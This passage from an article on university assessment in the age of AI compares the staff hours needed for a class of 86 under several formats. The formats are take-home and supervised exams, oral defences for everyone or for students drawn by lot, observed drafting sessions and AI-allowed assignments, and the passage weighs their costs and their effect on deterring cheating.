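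Teachers can watch students write by having them draft parts of a paper in class, which Chicago suggests as one option. This shows whether students can build an argument on their own, although they can still get ideas from AI between sessions. Teachers can also allow AI and grade the result, which measures what a student and a model produce together. That is useful to know about a future employee, but teachers can't tell much about whether the student contributed anything unless they also ask for a critique that requires knowledge the model lacks.

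### The hours for a class of 86

Whether universities adopt in-person exams may depend in practice on staff time. Poehlmann told Stanford's senate that running supervised exams with accommodations in very large courses was "a huge ask on faculty right now". She wanted the university's testing centre for students with accommodations to expand faster.

For a rough estimate for a class the size of ECON 1170, suppose marking takes 20 minutes a student, or about 29 hours in total, whether the work is an exam or a short paper. Suppose also that a third of the students, 29 of them, get time and a half, as in Sag's class, and use a separate room, with two supervisors in each room.

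For a three-hour exam, the main room then takes 6 hours of staff time and the second room takes 9, a total of 15 hours on top of the marking. An oral defence with 15 minutes of questions and 5 minutes for notes takes 20 minutes per student, or another 29 hours if one examiner sees everyone.

If students write the observed drafts in three two-hour sessions under the same arrangements, supervision takes 30 hours. Spending five minutes per student comparing the drafts with the finished paper adds 7 hours. For the assignment that allows AI, suppose marking takes 30 minutes instead of 20, because the marker also reads a record of how the student used AI.

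| Format | What it measures | Hours beyond basic marking | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home exam | What students can produce with any help they can get | 0 | 29 |
| Supervised three-hour exam | What they can do alone in limited time | 15 | 44 |
| Take-home exam, then an oral defence for everyone | Whether they understand what they handed in | 29 | 57 |
| Take-home exam, then an oral defence for 20 students drawn by lot | The same, but for fewer than a quarter of the class | 7 | 35 |
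| Paper drafted in three supervised sessions | How they develop an argument | 37 | 66 |
| Assignment that allows AI | What they and the AI can do together | 14 | 43 |

The 15 extra hours for the supervised exam look modest compared with the time misconduct complaints could take. If Serrano spent half an hour writing each of 50 complaints, they would take him 25 hours before Brown held any hearings.

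Separate rooms can quickly increase the hours of supervision needed. Caltech's *Guide to Proctored Exams* warns teachers that some students may need total silence and others white noise, so each may need a room alone. If five of the 29 students with extra time needed their own rooms, supervising them would add 22.5 hours, more than the two larger rooms combined. Serrano would need nine supervisors at once. Caltech also lets undergraduates work no more than 12 hours a week as teaching assistants, and many courses have no assistants at all. A shared testing centre therefore makes sense, because one supervisor there can watch students from several courses.

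Oral exams have drawbacks that the table leaves out. One examiner would need nearly four eight-hour days to see the whole class, and students on the first day could tell the others what to expect, so the examiner would need a stock of equally difficult questions. Some students who understand a proof freeze when a professor asks about it, and marking can't be anonymous when the examiner knows the student. A second examiner would make the marks more reliable but would double the staff time spent on questioning.

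Drawing 20 names by lot avoids most of this expense and gives each student a 23% chance of having to explain the exam. If half of the cheaters who are drawn can't explain it, a cheater faces roughly a 12% chance of exposure. Ana counts the penalty as 20 points, so the lottery raises her expected penalty for cheating by about 2.3 points, and anything above one point was enough to keep her honest. The scheme would fail if students thought they could learn ChatGPT's proof the night before the interview. A wrong answer in the interview shouldn't be enough to convict anyone, because an honest student can forget a step.

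For a course like Serrano's, which tests what students can prove without help, a supervised exam is the most direct measure for the money. He could add one hard take-home problem with the lottery, worth a small part of the grade, to keep some of what he liked about take-home exams. A history seminar would lose too much by switching to supervised exams. Oral defences of 12 students' papers would take four hours, and the professor would probably have spent some of that time discussing the papers with them anyway.
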